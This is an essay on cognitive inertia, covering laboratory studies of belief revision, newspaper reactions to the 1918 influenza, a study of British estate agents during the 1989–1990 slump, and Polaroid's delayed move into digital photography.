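# Cognitive inertia: failing to revise mental models when circumstances change

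## What cognitive inertia is, and what laboratory studies show

Cognitive inertia is the tendency of people and organisations to keep interpreting new information through a mental model that is out of date. In the United States, the deadly second wave of the "Spanish" influenza reached Boston at the end of August 1918, but for most of September towns further inland read about it and did almost nothing. For *Waiting for the Flu*, the historian Tom Dicke (2014) searched about 170 newspapers and found the word "influenza" on 514 pages that September, compared with 13 a year earlier. Yet from places the disease had not reached, he found no worried letters to the editor and only one editorial asking for preparations, in Ogden, Utah. A New York Tribune writer joked that the new disease was probably just ordinary flu. Dicke attributes the calm to readers continuing to think of it as the disease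 they knew. Almost every adult had had flu or knew someone who had, and considered it a seasonal nuisance. Earlier flu pandemics had killed about one in every thousand people infected, while this one killed about 25 in every thousand.

Those readers had a mental model, a simplified picture of how some part of the world works, which a person uses to interpret information and choose actions. Nobody can do without such models. *Belief formation, organization, and change* (Wyer and Albarracin, 2005), a review of the psychology of belief, describes how people use them to fill in what a message leaves out. Someone who hears that John went to a Chinese restaurant, ordered fried rice and paid $14 will assume that John ate the meal, and may later remember having heard so. Similarly, someone who read the word "influenza" could assume a few days in bed and a recovery. People also rely on the knowledge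 that comes to mind most easily, usually what they have used recently and often, and they stop searching once they feel confident enough. A model that has served for decades therefore has a large advantage over one based on two weeks of news reports.

Cognitive inertia, stated more exactly, means keeping a mental model, or revising it too little or too late, after circumstances have changed. Authors disagree on how much the term covers. Some confine it to ways of interpreting information and leave persistence in a belief to other terms. Dicke includes both beliefs and habits of thought, and treats the whole thing as a case of what psychologists call irrational belief persistence. In management research Gerard Hodgkinson used the term for estate agents whose picture of their competitors stayed put while the property market fell, and Polaroid's trouble with digital cameras is another well-known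 case. The line between belief and interpretation is hard to hold in practice. "Flu does not kill healthy adults" is a belief, and it also shapes how the person who holds it reads a casualty figure. (Clinicians use the same two words for a component of apathy, seen for instance in Parkinson's disease, in which patients struggle to form plans and to switch between ways of thinking.)

### McGuire's unmentioned conclusion

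The term goes back to the American social psychologist William McGuire, who published *Cognitive consistency and attitude change* in 1960. McGuire wanted to know how changing one belief affects another that logically depends on it. Participants first rated how probable they found a number of statements. Some of these formed a syllogism, with two premises, a and b, and a conclusion, c, that follows if both are true. A week later, the participants read messages meant to change some of their ratings. They rated the statements again immediately afterward and a week after that. McGuire focused on the ratings of a conclusion that the messages had not mentioned.

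If the premises are independent, and the conclusion is true exactly when both of them are, a consistent person's beliefs obey a simple rule:

p(c) = p(a) × p(b)

When a message moves the premises by Δp(a) and Δp(b), the conclusion has to move by

Δp(c) = Δp(a) × p(b) + Δp(b) × p(a) + Δp(a) × Δp(b)

In a hypothetical case, a parent thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the river will flood this spring and a 0.6 chance that any flood would reach the school, so the chance of a flooded school is 0.30. A hydrologist's report then raises the first figure to 0.8 without mentioning the school. The parent's estimate for the school should rise to 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. McGuire found that people's belief in the unmentioned conclusion at first moved only about half as far as it should have, which would leave this parent at 0.39. A week later, the shift was large enough to make their beliefs consistent. McGuire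 attributed the initial shortfall to cognitive inertia, and later writers called the slow adjustment "seepage".

Some of that shortfall could come from the rule itself. Robert Wyer pointed out that a conclusion can be true for reasons that have nothing to do with the premises, and proposed a fuller version, which Wyer and Albarracin set out:

P(C) = P(A) × P(C given A) + P(not A) × P(C given not A)

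In several experiments this formula matched people's stated beliefs to within about 0.05, with no adjustable parameters. If the parent also sees a 0.2 chance that the school floods even when the river does not, for example from a burst water main, the estimate for the school starts at 0.40 and should rise to 0.52. A parent who raises the estimate by exactly 0.12 is being consistent, but under the simpler rule the increase should be 0.18, so the same parent would be counted as a third short.

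The catching-up also has other possible explanations. Asking people to state related beliefs close together tends to make those beliefs more consistent later, even without persuasion. McGuire named this the Socratic effect. Rosen and Wyer confirmed it in 1972 with two sessions a week apart, though Henninger and Wyer found four years later that it appeared only when people had rated the conclusion before the premises. The questionnaire alone might therefore account for part of the improvement during the second week of McGuire's study. The gap between premises and conclusion can also close if the persuaded person's belief in the premise starts to fade. It seems safe to conclude only that people can accept a new fact and, for a while, not revise their beliefs about what it implies. The newspapers of 1918 fit that description quite well, since reporters gave the numbers of sick and dead fairly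 accurately but drew almost no conclusions for their own towns.

### How much revision is enough

Judging whether people revise their beliefs too little requires a standard for how much they should revise them. Under Bayes' rule, the new odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis. In 1968, the psychologist Ward Edwards described the best-known test of people against this standard. One bag holds 700 red chips and 300 blue, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips, returning each to the bag before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. Participants estimate the probability that the chips came from the mostly red bag.

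Each red chip multiplies the odds in favour of the red bag by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by the same amount. The four blue chips cancel four of the red ones, which leaves odds of (7/3)^4, or about 30 to 1, and a probability of about 0.97. Most people answer somewhere between 0.7 and 0.8. Because each chip multiplies or divides the odds, the logarithm of the odds can be used to measure how much of the evidence a person has used. An answer of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1, and log 3 is about a third of log 30, so that person has used about a third of the evidence. A person who answers 0.7 after all twelve draws has moved only as far as a single red chip would justify.

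Edwards called this conservatism. People move a probability in the right direction, but by less than Bayes' rule requires. Conservatism differs from cognitive inertia because both bags start out equally likely, so nobody in the experiment has an old model to cling to. Comparing people's estimates with Bayes' rule measures how far they fall short, but doesn't explain why. Some psychologists suggest that people anchor on the initial 0.5 and adjust too little. Martin Hilbert argued in 2012 that noise in memory would be enough to produce the effect, because a person who misremembers one item in five as its opposite will report 0.8 where the evidence warrants certainty.

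The same arithmetic shows when it is right to keep an old view. Suppose someone has good grounds, before any draw, for putting the odds against the red bag at 1,000 to 1. After seeing the same twelve chips, that person should put the probability of the red bag at about 3 per cent. This answer is correct, though it looks stubborn to an observer. Whether persistence is reasonable therefore depends on how good the grounds for the old view were, as well as on the new evidence.

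### When the evidence is withdrawn

Belief perseverance, the phenomenon most often confused with cognitive inertia, means holding on to a belief after the evidence that produced it has been discredited. Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard ran the classic experiment in 1975. They showed participants 25 pairs of suicide notes, one real and one fake in each pair, and asked them to pick out the real one. They then told some participants that they had got 24 right and others that they had got 10, regardless of their answers. Afterward, the experimenters explained that the scores were invented and assigned at random, and asked participants to estimate how well they had really done.

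Participants with the high invented score still thought they had done better than the average student, and those with the low one still thought they had done worse. In a second experiment, observers who watched the session and overheard the debriefing also kept their first impression of the participant's ability. A fuller debriefing, in which the experimenters described perseverance and how it comes about, generally did correct the participants' views of themselves.

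People in that experiment should go back to what they believed before they saw the scores, because the scores were worthless from the start. In cognitive inertia, the old evidence was accurate but is no longer a good guide to the present. After decades of mostly mild flu, a doctor in 1910 who told a healthy patient to expect a quick recovery was giving sound advice. Since no one can correct such evidence by retracting a false report, people have to notice for themselves that circumstances have changed.

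### Detecting a change of regime

Noticing that is hard, because a changed world and a run of bad luck can look the same at first. A regime shift is a change in the process that generates the evidence, rather than chance variation within the same process. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, studied such shifts in the laboratory using coloured balls. In the first of three experiments, 40 participants at the University of Chicago watched a computer draw balls from a mostly red bin. Before each draw, there was a fixed chance that the computer would switch permanently to a mostly blue bin. Participants knew the contents of both bins and the chance of a switch, and after each ball they estimated the probability that the switch had happened. The bins ranged from 60/40 mixtures, where a ball's colour is weak evidence of which bin it came from, to 90/10 mixtures. The chance of a switch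 ranged from 2 to 20 per cent.

Suppose the first two balls are both blue. With 60/40 bins and a 5 per cent chance of a switch before each draw, there are three histories to compare:

- the computer switched before the first ball: 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0180
- it switched before the second: 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.0114
- it has not switched: 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.1444

The first two make up 17 per cent of the total, so a switch is still unlikely. With 90/10 bins and a 20 per cent chance of switching, the same calculation gives about 96 per cent. *Learning to detect change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2025), the source of the example, gives 0.92 for the second case, which is the value for a 10 per cent chance of switching. Someone who answers 60 per cent in both cases has overreacted badly in the first and underreacted in the second.

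Participants made errors of this kind. They adjusted to the bins and to the chance of a switch, but too little, and relied mostly on the balls they saw. Massey and Wu call this system neglect. Participants underreacted most often when signals were precise and the environment was unstable, and overreacted most often when signals were noisy and the environment was stable.

This pattern also helps explain why people are too cautious with evidence in some experiments and leap to conclusions in others. Griffin and Tversky had argued in 1992 that people attend to how striking a sample is and neglect how large it is. Suppose a coin is biased 70 per cent towards either heads or tails. Getting 32 heads in 60 tosses is slightly better evidence for heads than getting 4 in 5, because only the surplus of heads over tails counts, and that is four in the larger sample and three in the smaller. But 4 in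 5 looks more convincing. People therefore revise their beliefs too much after small, striking samples and too little after large, undramatic ones.

These laboratory results therefore don't support the claim that people always react too slowly to change. System neglect predicts where underreaction will be relatively more common, and it is compatible with overreaction everywhere. Massey and Wu compare two companies, though they are cautious about anecdotes. Schwinn dismissed the mountain bike as a fad and lost its dominance of the American bicycle market. Xerox saw Japanese chipmakers moving towards X-ray manufacturing in the late 1980s and shifted significant resources to follow them, but the expected revolution did not happen. Anyone who collects only cases in which the change turned out to be real will find many underreactions like Schwinn's and miss overreactions like Xerox's.

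Other tasks produce a similar pattern. Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011), in *Demand Forecasting Behavior*, asked people to forecast from a series of past figures. Participants overreacted to their own forecast errors in relatively stable environments and underreacted in unstable ones, and the overreaction hurt their performance more. Practice weakened the pattern only modestly when Li and colleagues gave 240 students 20 rounds each in a single unchanging system, paid them for accuracy, and told them after every round when the switch had come. Some groups with highly informative signals improved, others did not, and average performance stayed flat.

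These results don't fit well with what happened in 1918. Flu pandemics were rare, and the early reports were short and contradictory. Based on the experiments, we would expect relatively more overreaction in such a stable environment with noisy signals, but American towns underreacted. One plausible reason is that the experimenters tell participants about both bins. Participants know that a blue bin exists, what is in it, and that a switch may come at any moment. A newspaper reader in Missouri had no mental model of a deadly flu to compare with the ordinary kind. The urn experiments measure how well people choose between two models they already hold. They are much less informative about how people come to suspect that they need a new one, which may be the harder part of the problem outside the laboratory.

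### Inertia or motive

A critic might accept the experiments but still say that, in real life, people fail to revise their beliefs because they don't want to. According to this motivated-reasoning objection, wanting to reach a conclusion affects which evidence people look for and how severely they judge it. Wishes do seem to influence beliefs. Wyer and Albarracin report an experiment of their own from 2001 in which people came to like a course of action because of an unrelated mood, and then raised their estimates of how likely it was to turn out well.

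The two explanations predict different things, so it should be possible to tell them apart. If people are slow to revise because their model is outdated, they should be about equally slow to accept welcome and unwelcome news that contradicts the model to the same degree. If they are slow because of motive, they should accept welcome news quickly. A bystander who shares the old model but has nothing at stake should be slow under the first explanation and noticeably quicker under the second. Changing the stakes while holding the evidence fixed would be an even cleaner test, but historical cases rarely allow it.

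People can fail to revise a belief even when they have no motive to keep it. Nobody in the urn experiments had any reason to prefer red to blue. In the suicide-note experiment, participants with low scores kept an unflattering view of themselves, and the observers had no pride to protect. Motive may still matter among managers and officials, who usually have something to lose.

Dicke compares reactions to the 1918 flu with reactions to cholera and typhoid in the same era. He does so for another purpose, but the comparison works fairly well as a test. When cholera or typhoid approached, newspapers filled with anxiety and calls for action. Americans presumably wanted to escape cholera just as much as flu, so wishful thinking alone does not explain why they were alarmed by one and joked about the other. They reacted differently because they expected the diseases to have different effects. The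 comparison is less useful for ruling out wartime motives, since his cholera reports date from 1911 and 1914, before the United States entered the war. To counter the idea that editors suppressed the news to protect morale, Dicke points to the large amount of coverage and its general accuracy.

### Three conditions for a diagnosis

A diagnosis of cognitive inertia needs three things to be true:

1. The mental model no longer fits the circumstances.
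2. Evidence of this was available to the people concerned at the time.
3. They revised the model by less than that evidence warranted.

If circumstances had not changed, people were right to persist. If circumstances had changed but people had no evidence of it, they made an ordinary forecasting error. It is usually hardest to establish that people failed to revise their beliefs, because outsiders see actions more easily than beliefs. A person can fully revise their beliefs and still do nothing, because acting is expensive, somebody else's job, or unlikely to help.

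The influenza of 1918 easily meets the first condition. Its death rate was higher, and nearly half of the Americans it killed were between twenty and forty. It meets the second only for a short period. Until late August, as Dicke says, reports described a flu that was unusually contagious but still fit readers' understanding of flu, especially in a Europe worn down by four years of war. By 26 September, the morning paper in Springfield, Missouri, was reporting 5,000 new cases and 155 deaths in army camps in a single day, and more than a thousand deaths in New England in ten days. The camp figures give a crude ratio of three deaths per hundred new cases, among young men who were clearly not starved. The same front page reported that a large naval station near Chicago had its outbreak under control. Springfield's first reported flu death came four days later.

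The evidence for the third condition is good but not conclusive. Dicke infers what people believed largely from what newspapers did not print, and he acknowledges that health officials in some cities may have made unreported plans. But he also found that Springfield's doctors had made no preparations a month after the second wave reached the country, and that they had spent an evening that September listening to an after-dinner talk about diabetes. Preparing would have been worthwhile, since a 2007 study of 43 American cities found a strong association between early, sustained public health measures and a milder epidemic.

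## Estate agents in a falling property market, 1989–1990

Asking people about their mental model both before and after circumstances change would be a better test than Dicke's newspapers allow. Hodgkinson (1993) tried this in *Strategic Cognition in a Mature Industry* with British estate agents, who sell houses for their owners, as the 1980s property boom turned into a long slump.

### The theory of a shared map

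Hodgkinson's doctoral thesis tests a theory called competitive enactment, which Joseph Porac, Howard Thomas and Charles Baden-Fuller set out in 1989 in a study of Scottish knitwear makers. The theory concerns the competitor map, a manager's mental model of who the rivals are and how they differ. According to the theory, rival managers' maps grow alike because the managers face the same technical problems, which have few workable solutions, and because they talk to one another and copy what seems to succeed. They then act on the shared map, so the market comes to resemble it. Eventually too many firms crowd into the same few positions and those positions become unprofitable, but nobody tries anything else because the shared map shows no alternative.

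The Scottish firms made about 3 per cent of the world's knitted outerwear. When researchers asked 17 top managers about their competitors, the managers named almost nobody except other Scottish makers of expensive, classic cashmere sweaters, although producers in Italy, the United States and the Far East were far larger. They tried to stand out through small variations in colour and design, and most did not consider competing on price, new fibres or fashion. This could be a blind spot or a sensible view of the market, since a maker of costly cashmere may not lose many customers to a mass producer. The study describes a single period, so it can't show whether managers would have kept the same view of their competitors after the market changed. Hodgkinson (1997), in *The cognitive analysis of competitive structures*, called the theory a potential breakthrough but found the evidence for several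 of its propositions inadequate.

Whether rivals appear to share a mental model depends on what researchers measure. Rhonda Reger interviewed 24 strategists at six Chicago banking groups and reported in 1990 that they agreed surprisingly little about which dimensions mattered. Three years later, Reger and Anne Huff used the same answers to compare how the bankers grouped their competitors, and found considerable agreement.

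### From ratings to a map

Hodgkinson recruited firms from the Yellow Pages in Yorkshire, Humberside and the East Midlands. Between July and October 1989, 208 people in 58 firms completed a long questionnaire. They included owners of small local businesses as well as managers, valuers and negotiators at national chains. Twelve to eighteen months later, 114 of them, in 41 firms, completed it again.

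The questionnaire listed 20 categories of estate agency, one of which was the respondent's own business. For each of the others, such as "a solicitor agent", "an independent estate agent" or "an estate agent with a poor reputation", the respondent named an actual competitor. Respondents then rated all 20 firms on 21 seven-point scales, including size of branch network, scale of charges and quality of staff.

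That makes 420 ratings per person, which is too many to compare by eye. Hodgkinson used multidimensional scaling, a technique that turns such ratings into a map on which similar things lie close together. The first step is to calculate how far apart respondents place any two categories, j and k, on a given scale:

d(j, k) = √[ (1/N) × Σ (rating of j − rating of k)² ]

The sum runs over all N respondents. Suppose three people rate the branch network of a building-society agent at 7, 6 and 6, and that of an independent agent at 2, 3 and 2. The differences are 5, 3 and 4, so the distance is about 4.1. If the same people rate service to sellers at 4, 5 and 4 for the building-society agent and 5, 5 and 6 for the independent, the distance on that scale is about 1.3. A computer program then arranges 20 points to match all these distances as closely as possible, much as one could draw a map of England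 from a table of the distances between its towns.

The program also estimates how far the common map must be stretched along each dimension to match one person's ratings. These weights measure how much each dimension matters to that person. Two dimensions accounted for 84.6 per cent of the variation in the ratings, and a third would have added only 1.7 percentage points. Hodgkinson named the dimensions by checking which scales went with each. He called the first market power because the scale for size of branch network had a weight of 0.94 on it and 0.00 on the second. He called the second quality because the scale for service to sellers had a weight of 0.96 on it and 0.10 on the first. Respondents generally placed successful agents high on both dimensions.

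### A falling market and an unchanged map

Hodgkinson compared the answers of people who replied in both waves. In the table, a t-value above about 2 means that chance alone would rarely change the average that much. The last column shows how well a person's first answer predicts their second.

| Measure | 1989 | 1990 | t-value | Correlation between waves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived buoyancy of the local market | 3.09 | 2.33 | 8.43 | 0.32 |
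| Reported strategy | 4.14 | 4.03 | 1.47 | 0.76 |
| Prospects for growth in the coming year | 4.84 | 4.61 | 2.02 | 0.07 |
| Relative weight of quality and market power | −0.18 | −0.19 | 0.17 | 0.57 |

The relative weight is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of a person's quality weight to their market-power weight. A value of −0.18 means that quality counted about 66 per cent as much as market power, and −0.19 means about 65 per cent. Hodgkinson also built a new group map from the second set of answers and aligned it with the old one by rotating and rescaling, which preserves the relative distances within each map. The two maps shared 98 per cent of their variance.

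Hodgkinson (1997), in *Cognitive Inertia in a Turbulent Market*, described these results as entirely consistent with cognitive inertia. The paper defines the danger as relying so heavily on a mental map of competitors that one fails to notice changes in business conditions until they are widespread. But the estate agents did notice the slump, as their ratings of the market fell by almost one standard deviation. If they showed inertia, they did so by failing to work out what the slump meant for competition, which is closer to McGuire's finding that people accept a new premise before they revise the conclusion.

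### How much the stability proves

I would not put much weight on the 98 per cent figure, for two reasons that come from the thesis. First, when Hodgkinson compared the 1989 answers of people who later dropped out with those of people who stayed, the two group maps shared 95 per cent of their variance. Apparently any large group of these agents would produce nearly the same map, because averaging removes most of what is particular to each person. Second, the categories keep the map stable. Whichever firm a respondent writes in as "an estate agent with a poor reputation" will get low marks for quality, so a firm could lose its good name between 1989 and 1990 and move from one category to another without shifting any point on the map.

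Hodgkinson answers the concern that the questionnaire created the map by pointing out that one company produced a different one. Its 19 respondents used three dimensions and did not link profit to size. This shows that the questionnaire allowed for other maps, but not that it would detect a firm changing category. The exception also suggests that people in the same market could see it differently. Hodgkinson gave the exception less weight because the company's map still shared 71 per cent of its variance with a composite of nine such maps.

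The individual weights are better evidence, and they were much less stable. A correlation of 0.57 means that a person's weight in 1989 accounts for only about a third of the variation in 1990. The average changed little because many individual weights moved in opposite directions. Some people may have revised their competitor maps, or the questionnaire may just measure each person imprecisely. Repeating the questionnaire after a week, when nothing in the market had changed, would have helped to distinguish real revision from measurement error.

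It is also unclear that the slump called for a new map. Market power and quality are very general dimensions. A homeowner can choose between a heavily advertised chain and a small firm with attentive staff in good years and bad, so an agent who describes rivals in these terms has not made an obvious mistake. The best evidence that the agents' map did not fit the market is that they tended to see the large chains as successful, although in the first half of 1989 the Prudential lost £24.7 million on its 800 branches and Royal Life lost £14.5 million on 782. The Prudential later left the business, with estimated losses of around £300 million. However, it had bought most of those branches by the summer of 1988, before Hodgkinson's study began, so an unchanged map in 1990 cannot explain the purchases. Buying at the top of a boom might be an ordinary forecasting error.

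The measure of strategy has a similar weakness. It averages people's ratings of how innovative, risk-taking, proactive and far-sighted their firm is, so it would miss a decision to close branches. Firms were cutting back during the study. When Hodgkinson asked why questionnaires had not come back, contacts at the larger firms often explained that they had made many staff redundant. Royal Life Estates went from 760 offices in May 1990 to 608 in December 1991. These firms reacted to the slump, even if their staff still described the company's style in the same words.

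In these data, the map was not closely tied to strategy either. In 1989, people who described their firm's strategy as innovative and forward-looking gave somewhat more weight to quality, with a correlation of 0.35. By 1990 the correlation had fallen to 0.18 and was no longer statistically significant. Weights in 1989 predicted reported strategy in 1990 (0.29), but strategy in 1989 also predicted later weights (0.21), so it is hard to say which influenced the other.

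House sales had peaked in August 1988, when buyers rushed to beat a change in mortgage tax relief, so the first questionnaire arrived about a year after the boom ended. Agents who revised their maps quickly would have done so before Hodgkinson first measured them, and slower ones may have done so after the second questionnaire. By 1993, the larger chains were creating separate brands for first-time buyers and for expensive homes. Agents in late 1990 also had some reason to wait, because the housing market regularly alternates between good and bad spells, and this slump could have been another bad spell rather than a regime shift.

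Nearly half of the original respondents did not return the second questionnaire. They had been more optimistic about growth than those who did (5.20 against 4.84) and had less experience. The slump must have contradicted their expectations most sharply, so their second answers would have been the most informative. Their relative weights in 1989 were almost the same as everyone else's, which is reassuring about the starting point, but we don't know how they reacted to the slump.

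Hodgkinson accepts that the method may have produced some of the agreement, and that a fixed list of named competitors might have given a more complicated map. Firms volunteered, so successful ones may be over-represented, and the sample left out London, the South East and East Anglia, where the slump was worst. He also says that a longer interval might have given different results. The study shows that estate agents kept describing competition in the same broad terms through a year of falling sales. It is much weaker evidence that they revised their views too little.

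### Old maps after deregulation

It is easier to show that people revised too little when an outside standard shows that their old mental model is wrong. Deregulation created such a case in the American financial industry by removing many of the legal barriers between lines of business. Reger and Palmer (1996), in *Managerial Categorization of Competitors*, found that managers still sorted competitors by the obsolete industry boundaries, and did so more in quick, automatic judgements than in controlled ones, which they thought through. Habit therefore seems to explain part of the problem, and deliberate thought reduces it without removing it.

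Their second study complicates the theory that managers share a mental map. It compared three research projects spread over eight years in the same industry and found that managers' maps became more diverse as change sped up. Differences between the projects could explain part of this. But if the finding is right, managers agree less as a market changes, perhaps because some revise their maps sooner than others. Hodgkinson's 12 to 18 months may have been too short to detect this, or estate agency may have changed less fundamentally than finance did.

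### Scenario planning as a remedy

Hodgkinson's thesis recommends that companies regularly survey their staff's mental maps of competitors and discuss the results in workshops. In scenario planning, which has a similar purpose, managers write several plausible accounts of the future and check how the current strategy and its alternatives would perform in each. This is meant to make them less confident in any single forecast and make it easier for dissenters to speak up.

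Hodgkinson and Wright (2002), in *Confronting strategic inertia in a top management team*, gave an unusually frank account of a scenario planning exercise that failed. The company they call Beta Co depended on one main product that new technology might make obsolete. In *Scenario planning interventions in organizations*, Wright, van der Heijden and colleagues quote interviews with the nine senior managers before the exercise. One expected the company to be gone in ten years if it didn't change. But the managers were afraid of diversifying, and one called the team "talented amateurs" in the fields they might enter. Some thought the board should decide. Others said the product had another ten or twenty years, or hoped that becoming its only supplier would make diversification unnecessary.

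Hodgkinson and Wright explain the failure with Irving Janis and Leon Mann's 1977 theory of decision-making under stress. When people see serious risks in both carrying on and changing course, and have given up hope of a better option, they tend to stop looking for one. They put the decision off, hand it to somebody else, or exaggerate the merits of what they are already doing. Janis and Mann call this defensive avoidance. At Beta Co, the chief executive's behaviour made the avoidance worse. Wright and colleagues add that scenario planning can make such a team avoid the decision even more. It draws attention to futures in which the current business fails, which raises managers' stress unless the exercise also produces an alternative they can accept without dread. Wright and colleagues recommend interviewing managers beforehand to judge whether a team is ready.

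This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one company and on how the researchers sorted remarks into the theory's categories. A manager who said there was "no real rush to adapt" was procrastinating only if the company needed to adapt quickly, and the team may have disagreed about how long the product would last. Beta Co is also a doubtful example of cognitive inertia, because its managers had largely accepted that the old strategy was in trouble, and fear of the alternatives seems to have held them back.

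*Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024) tested scenario planning more fairly, using a business simulation in which players had to change strategy to succeed. Players who first imagined several different futures for the industry tended to have more confidence in new strategies, which made them more willing to adopt the winning one. The exercise helped less when players had done very well with the old strategy. This is a serious limitation, because managers with a long record of success are the most likely to need the exercise.

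## Polaroid and the move to digital photography

Polaroid's cameras delivered a finished print on the spot, and from the late 1940s to the late 1970s its sales grew by 23 per cent a year and its profits by 17 per cent. The company set up a digital imaging group in 1981 but did not launch a digital camera until 1996. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2001 (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2008).

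The best-known explanation comes from Tripsas and Gavetti (2000), in *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia*, a detailed case study based partly on interviews with people who had worked at Polaroid. They argue that managers' mental models determined where Polaroid looked for opportunities, and so which abilities it built up. They published before Polaroid went bankrupt, so the bankruptcy did not influence their choice of case, though the company's digital products were already in trouble.

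### Research and film

Polaroid's managers believed that large, long research programmes lead to great products and that great products create their own markets, so they saw little need for market research. The SX-70, an instant camera launched in 1972, took eight and a half years and $500 million to develop. The managers also believed in the razor-and-blade model, so Polaroid sold cameras at or below cost and aimed to make its profit on film. One manager explained that in photography "all the money is in the software", meaning the film.

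Polaroid's belief in research made digital imaging attractive. According to *Polaroid*, a set of MIT lecture slides by Davies that draws on the case study, the company opened a microelectronics laboratory in 1986. Digital imaging accounted for more than 40 per cent of the company's research spending by 1989 and 66 per cent by 1996.

Managers then judged the resulting products by whether they would sell film. Gavetti describes the conflict in Tuck School of Business' *The Business Case For An Open Mind*. From the mid-1980s, the digital group tried to build an electronic version of the classic Polaroid camera that would take and print pictures, but the sensors and printing weren't good enough. The group turned to a camera without a printer, and by 1993 it had a working megapixel prototype for consumers, arguably the first anywhere. But this camera used no consumables that Polaroid could sell.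 The engineers thought digital cameras were the future of photography and wanted to go ahead anyway. Senior managers overruled them, and the group had to work on a medical imaging machine instead, which flopped.

Evidence from the 1980s supports part of this account. The National's *How Polaroid's deep faith in research helped lead to its downfall* (2021) reproduces a 1985 company flow chart in which everything leads to a single box labelled "Instant Hard Copy". Digitalkameramuseum's *Polaroid 8801* describes a 1988 electronic camera that could store almost 14,000 pictures on a videotape and print them on Polaroid film. Polaroid evidently expected to adopt electronics and keep selling prints.

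Gavetti's retelling simplifies the order of events. The medical machine was apparently Helios, a printer for hospital scans. According to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging, Polaroid began developing Helios in 1986, seven years before the camera prototype, so managers did not invent it as an alternative to the camera. Helios does fit the belief in film, because it used a dry-processed film that hospitals would have to keep buying. Polaroid charged $55,000 to $60,000 for the printer and eventually agreed to sell the manufacturing and marketing rights to another imaging company.

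Polaroid announced a digital camera, the PDC-2000, in March 1996. The announcement, reprinted by Wanafoto (1996), lists three versions priced from $2,995 to $4,995. A reviewer at EPI-centre was surprised that Polaroid, with its mastery of instant pictures, had stayed out of digital imaging for so long, apart from some good scanners. In 1997, established products still brought in more than 90 per cent of Polaroid's revenue, and digital imaging had lost $120 million to $130 million.

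The belief in doing everything through in-house research seems to have weakened. Polaroid sold its microelectronics laboratory to MIT in 1993, and IBM manufactured the sensor that Polaroid had designed for the PDC-2000. The belief in film and other consumables lasted longer, even though Gary DiCamillo replaced the previous chief executive in 1995. When Polaroid unveiled two new printing technologies, DiCamillo said, "There's very little profit in selling cameras" (InternetNews, *Opal, Onyx Spell Future for Polaroid*). By then Polaroid was second to Sony in digital camera sales. It had overcome its reluctance to sell digital cameras, but still expected to make its money from prints.

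### Was the belief out of date?

DiCamillo was largely right about cameras. Polaroid's bigger rival, Kodak, did not make a profit on consumer digital cameras until the second half of 2003 (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2022, *Kodak’s Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal*), and even then the profits were too small to save the company. The razor-and-blade model also survived the move to digital photography, since makers of inkjet printers such as Hewlett-Packard earned good money on ink. Polaroid's weaker assumption was that people would still want instant prints in large numbers once they could look at pictures on a screen.

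Probably no one could have known this in 1993, when Polaroid's senior managers rejected the prototype. Digital cameras were expensive, their batteries ran down quickly, and most households had no good way to display the pictures. Worldwide sales first passed a million in 1999. The evidence that Polaroid met the first two of the three conditions for diagnosing cognitive inertia is therefore much better for 2000 than for 1993.

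The bankruptcy is also poor evidence of how much the mistake hurt Polaroid. Digital camera sales caught up with film camera sales only in 2002, the year after Polaroid filed. Fortune (2012) mentions heavy debt and the arrival of one-hour photo labs, which offered fairly quick prints from ordinary film. The management scholar Kamal Munir dates the start of the decline to the 1970s, when faulty batteries in the SX-70's film packs led Polaroid to make its own. Digital photography made all these problems worse, but Polaroid might have failed even without it.

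### Incentives, capabilities and identity

Even managers with an accurate view of the future might have held back a digital camera to protect film sales. In a hypothetical case, a customer will bring in $150 of film profit over the next few years, while selling that customer a digital camera would bring in $40 and end the film purchases. Let p be the chance that the customer will otherwise buy a rival's digital camera. Waiting is then worth (1 − p) × $150, and launching pays only if

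40 > (1 − p) × 150

which means that p has to exceed about 0.73. A company that expects to lose half its customers to digital rivals should still wait. From outside, this looks exactly like a failure to revise. The difference is that managers who are following incentives will change course once they expect most customers to leave anyway, whereas managers with an outdated model will not see that point coming.

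Another possibility is that Polaroid lacked the capabilities to succeed in digital cameras. At a 1986 seminar recorded in the MIT Communications Forum's *Electronic Still Photography*, Polaroid's Hugh MacKenzie said that image quality in electronic photography depended on the whole system, including storage, signal processing and viewing equipment. Experience with film chemistry was of limited use in these areas. Senior managers may have rejected the prototype because they did not expect Polaroid to outcompete electronics companies. Tripsas and Gavetti partly answer this objection by arguing that mental models influenced which capabilities the company developed. But the lack of abilities that would have taken ten years to build was a real constraint in 1993, whatever its cause.

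Tripsas later proposed a third explanation, organisational identity, in *Technology, Identity, and Inertia Through the Lens of “The Digital Photography Company”* (2009). Identity here means what insiders and outsiders consider central to an organisation. People notice and interpret new technology in ways that suit this identity, and the identity is hard to change because routines and outside expectations are built around it. The evidence comes from a start-up that served the digital photography market rather than from Polaroid. According to strategy+business, Tripsas followed the start-up for ten years, and it nearly missed the chance to move into digital storage more broadly, so the problem apparently also affects companies that were digital from the beginning.

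These explanations predict different choices for certain products. Managers who feared losing film sales would have accepted a camera without a printer if its buyers did not use Polaroid film. Managers who believed that profit comes only from consumables would have rejected it. If identity was the obstacle, managers would have been reluctant to sell a product unrelated to instant pictures, even one with profitable consumables. Helios doesn't help much to distinguish these explanations, because it used film and was aimed at a hospital market that Polaroid had mostly lost in the 1970s, so managers with either of the first two concerns could have accepted it. The PDC-2000 is slightly more informative. Few owners of a cheap instant camera would have replaced it with one costing $3,000, so fear of losing film sales is not a good reason to delay a camera at that price, although weak demand is.

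The best evidence would be the forecasts and minutes from when senior managers turned down the prototype. These might show how many film sales they expected to lose, what profit they expected on a camera, and how soon they thought rivals would sell one. Interviews are a poor substitute because people who know how digital photography turned out may remember their old views as clearer than they were, and engineers who were proved right have little reason to recall their own doubts. The interviews are still good evidence that there was a dispute and fairly good evidence of what each side argued, especially where documents such as the 1985 flow chart support them.

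A single company's case cannot show that the belief caused its difficulties. That requires a comparison with other companies, including some that held the same belief and survived, and some that abandoned it and failed. Kodak is close to an example of the latter.

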